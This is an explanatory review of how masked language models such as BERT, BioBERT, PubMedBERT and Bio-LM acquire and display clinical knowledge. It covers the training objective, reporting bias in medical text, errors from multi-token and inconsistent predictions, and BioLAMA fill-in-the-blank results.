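# Clinical knowledge in masked language models: the evidence and its limits

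## How a masked language model fills a blank in medical text

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides of the gap. Google researchers released the best-known example, BERT, in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) likened its training to the cloze test, in which a reader supplies the missing words of a passage. When the passage is medical, the model's predictions often look like medical knowledge. For example, it may complete "Hepatitis has symptoms such as ___" with "abdominal pain". Whether that amounts to knowing something about hepatitis depends partly on how the model arrives at the words and partly on what counts as clinical knowledge.

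Most masked language models are encoders, which turn text into numerical representations. Most chatbots are generative models, which write text by predicting each next token (a word or piece of one) from those before it. In 2026 the strongest systems for answering medical questions are generative, and encoders are mainly used to classify documents and extract items such as diagnoses or drug names. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which presents one of the newer encoders, cites low running costs as a reason encoders are still used on large collections of text. Most of the founding research on medical knowledge in masked language models dates from 2019 to 2024 and concerns models that are small by present standards. The standard version of BERT, for example, has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

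### From a sentence to a ranked list of guesses

A patient's notes might include the line "The patient takes insulin for diabetes and has hypertension." The model first splits this line into tokens. BERT has a fixed set of 30,000 tokens, which are the words and word pieces most frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. "Insulin" and "diabetes" are both tokens, but "hypertension" is not, so BERT splits it into "hyper" and "tension". The whole line becomes eleven tokens, including the full stop.

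A special marker, the mask, replaces "insulin". The model converts each token into a list of numbers (768 in standard BERT) that encodes the token and its position in the text. Twelve layers then revise these lists. In each layer, the new numbers for one position combine information from all positions, in proportions the model computes for each text. The mask carries no information about the missing word, so any useful information at its position must come from the surrounding words, such as "takes" on the left and "diabetes" on the right. A model that reads only from left to right could use just "The patient takes" at this point.

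From the final numbers at the masked position, an output layer computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(y_w)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(y_v)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the score of token $w$ and $V$ is the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The result is the masked-token probability, and sorting the vocabulary by it gives the ranked guesses. Suppose the vocabulary had only four entries, with scores of 5 for "insulin", 4 for "medication", 2 for "lithium" and 0 for "table". The probabilities would be about 0.70, 0.26, 0.035 and 0.005.

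During training the hidden word is on record, so a program can grade the guess automatically. The loss for one hidden token, which Michalopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UmlsBERT*, write out in full, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the original token $w^*$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(w^* \mid \text{context})$$

In the four-word example, the loss is about 0.35 if the original word was "insulin" and about 3.35 if it was "lithium". Training averages the loss over many hidden tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. The loss does not depend on how reasonable the other candidates were. "Medication" is a good completion of the line, but any probability the model gives it leaves less for the word the writer happened to use.

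### BERT's masking recipe

Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each training text at random and computed the loss only on those tokens. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token from the vocabulary, and left the other 10% unchanged. For every 1,000 tokens, the model therefore has to recover 150 on average, of which 120 are masked, 15 are replaced with random tokens and 15 are unchanged.

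This mixture is used because the mask never appears in the texts that people later give the model to classify, so a model trained only on masked positions would then meet a different kind of input. With the mixture, the model cannot distinguish original visible words from replacements (in the paper's example, "my dog is hairy" can become "my dog is apple"), so it has to build a representation of every token that takes the context into account. Learning is slower because only 15% of tokens yield a training signal on each pass, whereas a left-to-right model predicts every token. BERT went through its 3.3 billion words of text about 40 times. It also trained on a second task, predicting whether one passage followed another in the source.

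The original method selects tokens one at a time, so it can hide only part of a medical word. If "tension" is hidden and "hyper" is still visible, the model can fill the gap from spelling, with little help from the surrounding text. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, corrected this with whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word if it hides any. Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Multifaceted Natural Language Processing Task–Based Evaluation of Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, still used the original 15% selection and 80/10/10 split on the outpatient notes of 159,460 patients in Seoul.

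### What the main models read

BERT's training text was Wikipedia and a collection of books. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) argued in *BioBERT* that the mix of words in biomedical writing is too different from such general text for BERT to handle it well. They continued BERT's pre-training (the general training on unlabelled text that comes before any particular task) on abstracts from PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. They kept BERT's vocabulary to stay compatible with it, so BioBERT splits "Immunoglobulin" into seven pieces.

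In *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained a model from scratch on scientific papers, using a vocabulary drawn from those papers that shares only 42% of its tokens with BERT's. Gu and colleagues still considered this a compromise because nearly a fifth of the papers came from computer science. They trained PubMedBERT from scratch on PubMed text alone and built its vocabulary from the same text. BERT splits the drug name "naloxone" into four pieces and SciBERT splits it into three, while PubMedBERT keeps it as a single token.

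Lewis, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Language Models for Biomedical and Clinical Tasks*, trained a family of models now known as Bio-LM. The models follow the design of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained in larger batches on more text. Their training text differs, and some variants, including the best performers, were also trained on hospital notes. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, continued training BERT and BioBERT on hospital notes. Later studies that use the name ClinicalBERT mostly mean the version that began as BioBERT.

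| Model | Starting point | Text read in pre-training | Source of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and books (0.8 billion) | Wikipedia and books |
| SciBERT | None | 1.14 million full papers, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science | The same papers |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words); in some versions also full articles (13.5 billion) | As BERT |
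| PubMedBERT | None | 14 million PubMed abstracts (3.2 billion words) | PubMed |
| Bio-LM, variants with own vocabulary | None | PubMed abstracts (4.2 billion words) and full articles (9.6 billion); in some variants also hospital notes | PubMed |
| ClinicalBERT | BERT or BioBERT | About 2 million hospital notes (0.5 billion words) | As BERT |

A model fills each blank with one token from its vocabulary, so BERT cannot produce "naloxone", which is more than one token, at a single blank, however strongly the context points to it. Many medical terms are longer still. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test built from medical databases, which includes the hepatitis sentence above. The correct answers in this test average 4.52 tokens, so the model has to fill several blanks at once.

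ClinicalBERT's hospital notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive care records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2001 and 2012. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016), Johnson, Pollard and colleagues released the notes with vital signs, laboratory results and survival data, but the language models use only the notes. According to *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in clinical models, the database covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns, and its notes include nursing entries, radiology reports and discharge summaries.

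Alsentzer and colleagues listed their use of a single hospital as a limitation, since care differs between institutions. The patients were also in intensive care, so the associations a model learns from their notes will reflect unusually sick people. The successor database, MIMIC-IV, adds emergency department patients, but they also come from Beth Israel Deaconess. It holds data on about 365,000 people, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database.

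Researchers take many of the answers they check these models against from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large US database that combines many medical vocabularies and gives each concept an identifier. "Lungs" and "pulmonary", for instance, share an identifier. The UMLS also groups concepts by type, so that "inflammation" and "bleed" both fall under pathologic function, and it records relations between concepts.

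### Reading the blank directly, and fine-tuning

Researchers can use a pre-trained model in two ways, which support different conclusions about what it contains. One is to give it a sentence with a blank and read its ranked guesses. The model gets no further training, so its guesses must come from pre-training and the wording of the sentence.

The other is fine-tuning, in which the developer replaces the blank-filling output layer with a small new one and trains the whole network on labelled examples of one task. For example, Alsentzer and colleagues added a single layer to ClinicalBERT and used 11,232 labelled examples to teach it to judge whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The fine-tuned model outputs one of those three labels and no longer fills blanks.

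A good score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret as evidence of prior knowledge, because the labelled examples may have taught the model what it needed. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge* (Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2021) describes this as a recurring problem in the field. Results from Beltagy and colleagues suggest how large the problem can be. They compared models fine-tuned throughout with models whose pre-trained parameters they froze, training only a new classifier on top. One task was to identify how chemicals and proteins interact, scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Fine-tuned BERT, which was pre-trained on Wikipedia and books, scored 79.1, higher than the 75.0 of frozen SciBERT, which was pre-trained mostly on biomedical papers.

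Some experiments that resemble blank-filling test fine-tuned models. Kim and colleagues masked the disease names in patients' notes and had pre-trained models choose the right one from a list of 63. They trained the models on this task with the records of 4,000 patients, then tested them on 1,000 others. The scores therefore reflect both pre-training and task training.

Developers who expected their models to be fine-tuned saw little need to publish the blank-filling layer, and this has also limited the evidence. Sung and colleagues found the layer missing from the public copies of BioBERT and had to pre-train a new version. *Rewire-then-Probe* (2021) notes that PubMedBERT lacked it too, so researchers could not directly test one of the models with the best medical vocabulary.

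### Four meanings of "clinical knowledge"

Much of the disagreement over whether these models "know medicine" comes from people using that phrase for at least four different abilities. Success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

Terminology is knowledge of what medical words mean and which are equivalent. A model with this knowledge treats "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as the same condition and recognises "UTI" as a urinary tract infection. Alghanmi and colleagues sorted examples from existing tests of medical inference and found that many required only this knowledge.

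Databases store general links between medical concepts, such as the fact that insulin treats diabetes, as knowledge triples. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "hepatitis, has symptom, abdominal pain". Researchers turn a triple into a question with a prompt template, a fixed sentence with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object. The hepatitis triple contains no information about how often hepatitis causes abdominal pain, or how often abdominal pain is due to hepatitis.

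The likelihood that a patient has a disease depends on the person's age, history and findings, and on how common the disease is among similar people. Headache is linked to both migraine and brain tumour, but for most people with a headache, migraine is far more likely. A masked-token probability differs from this kind of likelihood, partly because the softmax divides a total of 1 among all the words in the vocabulary at each blank. The patient in the example above has both diabetes and hypertension, so the correct probability of each disease is close to 1, but the softmax cannot give both words a probability near 1 at a single blank.

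Diagnostic reasoning means working out which disease best explains a set of findings. In one example from Alghanmi and colleagues, a patient has neck pain, a growing heaviness behind the breastbone, pain in the left arm and sweating, from which a reader should infer an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The diagnosis depends on the combination, because each finding alone is linked to many conditions, and neck pain during exercise would usually suggest a strained muscle. Other examples in their collection require the same kind of inference from a treatment, a laboratory test or a procedure to the disease behind it.

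## What the training objective should teach, in theory

BERT's training does not directly teach any of these four abilities. In the masked-word task, a program hides words and corrects the model only on the probability it gave to them. A short calculation shows why the model still learns medical associations, and why these should match its training text, whether or not they hold for patients.

### The lowest possible loss

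Take a context $c$, such as "The patient takes ___ for diabetes", and suppose that it occurs many times in the training text with different words in the gap. Let $p(w \mid c)$ be the share of those occurrences in which the writer used the word $w$, and let $q(w \mid c)$ be the model's masked-token probability for that word. The model's average loss in this context is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

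$$-\sum_w p(w \mid c)\log q(w \mid c) = \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w \mid c)\log p(w \mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w \mid c)\log\frac{p(w \mid c)}{q(w \mid c)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how much writers' word choices vary in this context, and it does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when $q$ equals $p$ for every word and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

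Suppose writers used "insulin" in 60% of cases, "medication" in 30% and "tablets" in 10%. A model that reproduces these shares has an average loss of 0.90, the entropy of the distribution. A model that gives "insulin" 90% and the other two words 5% each has an average loss of 1.26, even though both models rank "insulin" first.

*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) gives this derivation for masked training as a whole, where the context varies between examples and several words may be missing at once. Training then minimises the average divergence over all contexts, weighted by how common each context is. In the limit, Torroba Hennigen and Kim expect the model's probability for a word at each blank to approach how often that word appears there in the text, given the visible words.

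To get close to those frequencies, a model has to use the information in the context about the missing word. In a hypothetical set of texts, half are about asthma and half are about gout. The missing word is "wheeze" in 80% of the asthma texts and "swelling" in the other 20%, and these percentages are reversed for gout. If a model ignored the disease name, the best it could do would be to give each word a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Using the name could lower the loss to 0.50. The difference of 0.19 is the mutual information between the disease name and the missing word, and it is the most that learning this association can reduce the loss.

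Many textbook facts produce regularities of this kind. For example, people who write about hepatitis tend to mention abdominal pain nearby. Grammar, spelling and one hospital's habits of phrasing also produce them, and the loss does not distinguish between these sources.

### Frequencies in texts and frequencies in patients

The frequencies in the derivation describe documents, which are not a random sample of patients. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain disease have a particular finding, and so do 10% of everyone else. If $\pi$ is the share of people who have the disease, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone with the finding has it:

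$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{0.80\,\pi}{0.80\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

At a prevalence of 1%, this is 0.008 divided by 0.107, or about 7.5%. Suppose that the disease interests doctors and accounts for 20% of the texts. The same formula then gives 0.16 divided by 0.24, or about 67%. A model that had learned these texts perfectly would give the disease a probability of 67% given the finding. That would be right for a specialist clinic where a fifth of the patients have the disease, but about nine times too high for the general population. More training on the same texts would not correct this, because the loss is lowest at 67%.

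Estimating the share of people with the disease who have the finding avoids this problem. That share is 80% in both the population and the texts, however many of the texts are about the disease. A prompt such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as ___" tests this direction, from disease to finding, whereas diagnosis goes from finding to disease. Good answers to such prompts are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would answer diagnostic questions.

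In principle, anyone who knew the prevalence and the disease's share of the texts could correct the 67%. In odds, 67% is 2 to 1. The odds of having the disease are 1 to 4 in the texts and 1 to 99 in the population, so the correction multiplies 2 by 4/99, which gives odds of 8 to 99, or 7.5% again. This works only if writers report the finding as often as patients have it, which they generally do not.

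### What writers leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". The text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. They attributed the bias to people leaving out what a reader can take for granted and dwelling on what is interesting or important. They also expected it to differ between genres, which matters for models trained variously on encyclopedias, research abstracts and hospital notes.

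Research papers overrepresent rare diseases relative to the number of patients. Shourick, Wack and Jannot (2021), in *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*, counted PubMed papers on 3,128 conditions. The median was 635 papers for diseases affecting 1 to 9 people per million and 3,085 for those affecting 1 to 9 per 10,000. Prevalence rises about a hundredfold between these groups but the number of papers only about fivefold, so the rarer diseases have roughly 20 times as many papers per patient. Paper counts still track prevalence. They predicted a disease's prevalence group well, and diseases affecting fewer than one person per million had a median of one paper each.

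The mismatch varies among broader disease categories. *Global distribution of research efforts* compared publications from 1999 to 2021 with disease burden, measured in years of life lost to illness, disability or early death. Cancers and neurological disorders had a larger share of papers than of disease burden, while cardiovascular diseases and respiratory infections had a smaller share.

Hospital and surgery notes describe individual patients, which removes some of this distortion but introduces another, because clinicians write down only part of what patients experience. *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test* found that patients in English general practice reported a median of five symptoms each, while their doctors recorded one. Some symptoms are also left out more often than others. *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer* compared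 medical charts with patients' reports and found that the charts mentioned pain for 75% of the patients who had it, but the other symptoms for only 4% to 36%. Doctors in filmed UK consultations similarly favoured clear-cut complaints. According to *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer*, they almost always wrote down abdominal "pain" but often left out "discomfort".

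Even pain often goes unrecorded when no clinician is present. *Making Symptoms Visible*, a study of children with cancer, found that the records included 62.5% of the children's reports of severe pain in hospital, but only 22% of those made at home. None of these studies used the notes that trained the main clinical models, but if those notes have the same gaps, an ideal model would overestimate pain and underestimate symptoms such as fatigue.

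Absent findings are a separate difficulty. A note rarely lists everything a patient does not have, so if it doesn't mention a fever, the patient may not have had one or nobody may have written it down. Explicit negatives can also be unreliable. One patient quoted in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* complained that a cardiologist's notes repeatedly said the patient "denied" symptoms the cardiologist had never asked about.

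Selective recording changes the 80% and the 10% in the Bayes example, as well as the prevalence. Suppose that writers mention the finding for 90% of patients who have both the finding and the disease, but for only 30% of those who have the finding without the disease. The finding then appears in 72% of the texts about patients with the disease and 3% of the rest. If patients with the disease still account for 20% of the texts, the ideal model's probability rises from 67% to about 86%.

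A model that generalises well might offset some of this bias, for example by inferring that people breathe from the many sentences that presuppose it. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this by having BERT and RoBERTa fill in what "the person" does and comparing their scores with how often people really do those things. The models were more accurate than the text counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying. Overall, their scores were further from real frequencies than the counts were (a divergence of 3.77 for BERT and 3.08 for RoBERTa, against 2.94 for the counts).

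The counts came from web text and BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, so part of BERT's gap may come from the difference in training text. Shwartz and Choi suggested that BERT overestimates the frequency of dying because Wikipedia has so many biographies of dead people. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) later studied much larger generative models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and found that scale overcame some of the bias for the typical colours of objects. Colour is a favourable case because a model can combine many indirect clues to it, whereas text offers fewer clues to how common a disease is.

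### Separate guesses for each blank

Everything so far concerns one blank, but many disease names take several tokens. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, pointed out that BERT predicts each hidden token as if it were independent of the other hidden ones. Suppose a note fits "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and "pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung's arteries) equally well, and each of the four words is one token. The correct probabilities are 50% each for "myocardial" and "pulmonary" at the first blank, and 50% each for "infarction" and "embolism" at the second. Drawing a word for each blank separately produces all four combinations equally often, so half of the answers are "myocardial embolism" or "pulmonary infarction". Pulmonary infarction is a real condition, the death of lung tissue, so a reader might not notice the error.

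The model in this example has made no mistake at either blank. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, whose own example is "New City" from a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City", describe the unavoidable error with a quantity called the conditional total correlation:

$$C = \sum_i H(y_i \mid x) - H(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the visible text, $y_i$ is the token at blank $i$, and $H$ is entropy. The sum adds up the uncertainty of each blank separately, and the last term is their joint uncertainty. In the medical example, each blank has one bit of uncertainty (a choice between two equally likely options), and so does the pair, because the first word determines the second. So $C = 2 - 1 = 1$ bit. When a model fills all the blanks simultaneously and independently, the divergence between its predicted distribution and the true one cannot fall below $C$, however well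 it has learned.

Filling the blanks one at a time removes this minimum error, because once "myocardial" is in place, the correct probability of "infarction" is 100%. This requires one run of the model per token, and the answer may depend on which blank is filled first.

Assuming that masked tokens are independent makes predictions much worse on real text. Torroba Hennigen and Kim hid pairs of tokens in English sentences and measured perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain. For adjacent tokens in one dataset, standard BERT's separate guesses had a perplexity of about 75 per token, while a joint distribution built from the same model's predictions for one blank at a time had a perplexity of about 22. When the two tokens were at random positions, and so usually less closely related, the figures were 19 and 13. The pieces of a disease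 name are normally adjacent, which is where assuming independence raises perplexity most.

The problem also affects newer systems that write text by starting from a row of masks and filling in several at a time. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes the remaining gap between these systems and models that write one token at a time to the independence assumption. One of the systems it covers, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, is most accurate when it fills in one token per step.

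### Probabilities that contradict each other

Filling blanks in turn assumes that the model's predictions for different blanks are consistent with each other. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) shows why they may not be. Consider a text of two words, each with two possible values. A joint distribution assigns probabilities to the four combinations, and because these add up to 1, only three can vary freely. A masked model produces four free numbers: one for the first word given each possible second word, and one for the second word given each possible first word. Nothing in its design forces these four numbers to fit a single joint distribution. For longer texts, the ratio of numbers produced to numbers needed grows roughly in proportion to length. A left-to-right model produces exactly as many numbers as the joint distribution needs, so this inconsistency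 cannot arise.

Young and colleagues' test for contradictions has a direct medical reading. Take the form "Diagnosis: ___. Main finding: ___." and consider asthma and gout as diagnoses, with wheeze and swelling as findings. If a single joint distribution lies behind the model's probabilities, then

$$\frac{q(\text{wheeze} \mid \text{asthma})\,/\,q(\text{swelling} \mid \text{asthma})}{q(\text{wheeze} \mid \text{gout})\,/\,q(\text{swelling} \mid \text{gout})} = \frac{q(\text{asthma} \mid \text{wheeze})\,/\,q(\text{gout} \mid \text{wheeze})}{q(\text{asthma} \mid \text{swelling})\,/\,q(\text{gout} \mid \text{swelling})}$$

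Both sides are the odds ratio, which measures how strongly the diagnosis and the finding are associated, and it should be the same whichever one is hidden. Suppose the model gives wheeze 80% and swelling 20% for asthma, and the reverse for gout. The left side is then 16. Suppose it also gives asthma 60% and gout 40% for wheeze, and the reverse for swelling. The right side is then 2.25. A different prevalence of asthma would not reconcile the two, because prevalence cancels out of the right side. Even someone who knows the prevalence in the training text therefore cannot safely use Bayes' theorem to convert such a model's symptom probabilities into diagnostic ones.

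Young and colleagues took 7,431 sets of word pairs from web pages. For each set, they calculated one of the eight probabilities in this equation from the other seven and compared it with the model's own figure. For both sizes of RoBERTa, the two differed by a factor of about 2.2 on average, and the calculated probability was sometimes greater than 1. Young and colleagues cautioned that choosing the word pairs differently could change the result. Torroba Hennigen and Kim used another method and also concluded that BERT's probabilities are incompatible with one another.

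Larger masked models have the same flaw. When UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, answered multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU under two different masking patterns, its answers differed 14% of the time. Combining the answers from several patterns often improved accuracy.

### From an ideal model to a trained one

Contradictions of this kind come from imperfect learning, meaning that the model has not reached the minimum in the derivation. *CONTESTS* (2024) notes that a masked model that only counted short word sequences would have consistent probabilities, since they would all come from the same counts. A model that matched the text exactly would also be consistent. However, even an ideal model would mix up disease names and overrate rare diseases.

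No real model reaches that minimum, and for most sentences it is unclear what reaching it would mean. Almost every long context occurs only once in the training text, with one word in the gap, so a model would minimise the loss on that text by memorising every sentence and giving each hidden word a probability of 1. The derivation is informative only if $p$ stands for the wider distribution of things people might have written. The model has to estimate that distribution by treating similar contexts alike, but the loss does not determine which contexts count as similar. Chang and Bergen (2023) surveyed more than 250 studies in *Language Model Behavior* and concluded that many weaknesses of language models come from generalising patterns in text too far or not far enough.

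Averaging the loss over all training examples also limits what a model learns about uncommon conditions. If a disease is relevant to one training example in 100,000, a loss that is 2 points too high on those examples raises the average by only 0.00002, and training does little to correct so small an error. Papers may cover a rare disease out of proportion to its number of patients and still mention it too seldom for the model to learn it well.

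A model can also lower its loss without learning the fact a researcher hopes to find. When "infarction" is hidden, the neighbouring word "myocardial" is a better clue than anything in the patient's history. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) studied this effect in BERT-like models trained on invented biographies, where the experimenters knew every fact in the text. The models tended to link a hidden word to the most closely related visible word, especially an adjacent one, instead of to the person the fact was about. They then often failed to answer questions about that person, except when the answer was a single word or a set of unrelated words, such as the day, month and year of a birth. Multi-word disease names are therefore difficult, and hiding all the pieces of one word, as PubMedBERT's training does, still leaves the other words of the name visible.

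The derivation also doesn't specify how a model gets from the context to its guess. In the line about neck pain, pain in the left arm and sweating, a model could give "coronary" a high probability because each phrase separately tends to occur near that word, or because it has learned what the combination means. If both methods gave the same probabilities, they would have the same loss, so researchers have had to use experiments to tell them apart. For instance, they have shuffled the words of the training text to see how much a model can learn without word order.

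## Fill-in-the-blank tests against medical databases

The simplest experiments take facts from a medical database and check whether a model can fill in a missing part. The method comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced a test of general knowledge called LAMA. For example, LAMA turns the triple "Dante, born in, Florence" into "Dante was born in ___" and credits BERT with the fact if "Florence" is its most probable word for the blank.

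Sung and colleagues applied the method to medicine in BioLAMA, the test that includes the hepatitis question. It has about 49,000 triples covering 36 relations. About 22,000 come from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which records how chemicals affect genes and diseases. About 21,000 come from the UMLS and about 6,000 from Wikidata, a public database of general facts. Much of the test is therefore closer to laboratory research than to clinical practice, and only two of the 36 relations concern the symptoms of a disease.

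### How a triple becomes a question

Sung and colleagues first removed triples that would make the test too easy or impractical. Domain experts picked the 16 most important of the 974 UMLS relations. The team dropped names longer than ten tokens, along with triples whose answer appears in the subject's name, as "iron" does in "iron deficiency". They also capped the most frequent answers in each relation at the frequency of the fifth most frequent, so that a model would gain less by repeating a common answer. Some questions still contained clues. For "DICER1 syndrome has a genetic association with ___", one model's first guess was "DICER1 gene", most of which it could copy from the question.

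For each relation, the experts helped write several prompt templates, and the team kept the one that scored best on development questions. Most diseases have several recorded symptoms, and any of them counts as correct. The score is top-k accuracy (Acc@k), the share of questions for which at least one recorded answer is among the model's first k guesses.

Sung and colleagues filled answers that need several blanks using a procedure from *X-FACTR* (2020), a test of factual knowledge in many languages. The model gets up to ten blanks and fills them one at a time, starting with the one where it is most confident. This makes it less likely to mix parts of different names than if it guessed each blank separately, but long answers remain hard. On *X-FACTR*'s English questions, one model got 31% of the single-token answers right and 6% of the longer ones. The model also has to compose each medical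 name itself, because BioLAMA gives it no list of terms to choose from.

### Scores on BioLAMA

The table compares three models with two simple alternatives. One is a search tool that looks up the subject and relation in an index of PubMed and returns the medical terms it finds. The other is a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer for each relation. Each model appears twice, once with the hand-written templates and once with prompts that a program tuned on example questions.

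| System | CTD, Acc@1 (%) | UMLS, Acc@1 (%) | Wikidata, Acc@1 (%) | Average Acc@1 (%) | Average Acc@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 11.13 | 9.67 | 5.76 | 8.85 | – |
| Search tool | 5.06 | 3.53 | 7.03 | 5.21 | 11.56 |
| BERT, hand-written prompts | 0.06 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 3.08 |
| BERT, learned prompts | 3.56 | 1.44 | 3.29 | 2.76 | 6.25 |
| BioBERT, hand-written prompts | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.67 | 1.75 | 6.09 |
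| BioBERT, learned prompts | 4.82 | 5.08 | 4.21 | 4.70 | 11.98 |
| Bio-LM, hand-written prompts | 1.77 | 3.44 | 11.97 | 5.72 | 14.03 |
| Bio-LM, learned prompts | 2.99 | 8.25 | 10.60 | 7.28 | 18.51 |

(For BERT with hand-written prompts, the paper prints an average of 0.86%, but its three scores average 0.68%, so two digits have probably changed places.)

Training on biomedical text clearly helped. BioBERT outperformed BERT, and Bio-LM outperformed both, which Sung and colleagues attribute to Bio-LM's biomedical vocabulary. Even so, the best model's top prediction was correct only 7.28% of the time, and its top five predictions included a correct answer 18.51% of the time. The majority baseline beat every model on the CTD and UMLS questions, and its average across the three sources, 8.85%, was also higher than any model's.

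The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the majority baseline uses information about which answers are common in the test, and a model with a hand-written prompt doesn't have that information. Bio-LM's 11.97% on the Wikidata questions is therefore the best evidence of medical knowledge in the table. It is twice the majority baseline, and BioLAMA's answers were used only to choose the template.

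Accuracy also varied widely between relations. On Wikidata's triples about which drug treats a disease, Bio-LM with hand-written prompts reached an Acc@1 of 22.46% and an Acc@5 of 39.75%, while the search tool reached 22.82% and 47.24%. Bio-LM's guesses changed sensibly with the disease. With learned prompts, they included the antivirals zanamivir and peramivir for influenza, drugs against fungi and worms for the parasitic infection cryptosporidiosis, and diazepam and botulinum toxin for tremor. At the other extreme, Bio-LM almost never named a bodily process that a given chemical increases.

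### The symptom questions

Bio-LM's first guess was correct on 27.71% of the 841 test questions for the UMLS symptom relation, the highest Acc@1 reported for any relation. A correct answer was among its first five guesses on 38.41% of them. The paper reports identical scores for the hand-written and learned prompts, which is odd because the learned score is an average over five training runs. Perhaps training never improved on the hand-written template it started from.

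Sung and colleagues list Bio-LM's guesses for four growths in very different parts of the body:

| Condition | First five guesses |
|---|---|
| Pituicytoma, a tumour near the pituitary gland | headache, headaches, pain, bone pain, pain and bleeding |
| Intravascular fasciitis, a benign growth in a blood vessel | pain, pain and swelling, swelling and pain, swelling, edema |
| Microfollicular adenoma, a benign growth usually found in the thyroid | headache, epistaxis, pruritus, itching, flushing |
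| Parosteal osteosarcoma, a bone cancer | pain, bone pain, pain and swelling, swelling and pain, pain and bleeding |

Two of these four lists contain a recorded answer. The condition's name has some influence, since headache comes first for the tumour inside the skull and bone pain comes second for the bone cancer. But bone pain also appears for the pituitary tumour, and headache comes first for the thyroid growth. "Pain" is a safe guess because many conditions cause it and any recorded symptom counts as correct. The paper gives majority baselines only for whole sources, so it is unclear how much of the 27.71% a model could get by always answering "pain".

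The guesses also show how strict marking can lower a score. "Headache" and "headaches" take up two of the five places, as do "pain and swelling" and "swelling and pain". For pulmonary tuberculosis, Bio-LM gave both "hemoptysis" and "haemoptysis", the American and British spellings for coughing up blood.

### Measuring prompt bias

To find out how far the answers depend on the disease, Sung and colleagues used a measure that Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, had developed for general knowledge. For each relation, they counted how often each answer came first across all the test questions. They then hid the subject as well, leaving a question such as "___ has symptoms such as ___", and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. Prompt bias is the Pearson correlation between these two distributions:

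$$r = \frac{\sum_o (h_o - \bar h)(m_o - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_o (h_o - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_o (m_o - \bar m)^2}}$$

Here $h_o$ is the share of questions for which answer $o$ came first when the disease was visible, $m_o$ is the probability of that answer when the disease was hidden, and bars mark averages over all answers. Suppose there are only four answers. With the disease visible, "pain" comes first in 40% of questions, "headache" in 30%, "fever" in 20% and "cough" in 10%. With the disease hidden, their probabilities are 35%, 40%, 5% and 20%. The prompt bias is then 0.65.

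All the language models had values above 0.6, higher than the search tool's, and BERT had the highest. So the wording of the question alone was a strong predictor of a model's answers. When an answer such as "pain" is both the model's default and a common correct answer, a correct response is weak evidence that the model connects it with the disease.

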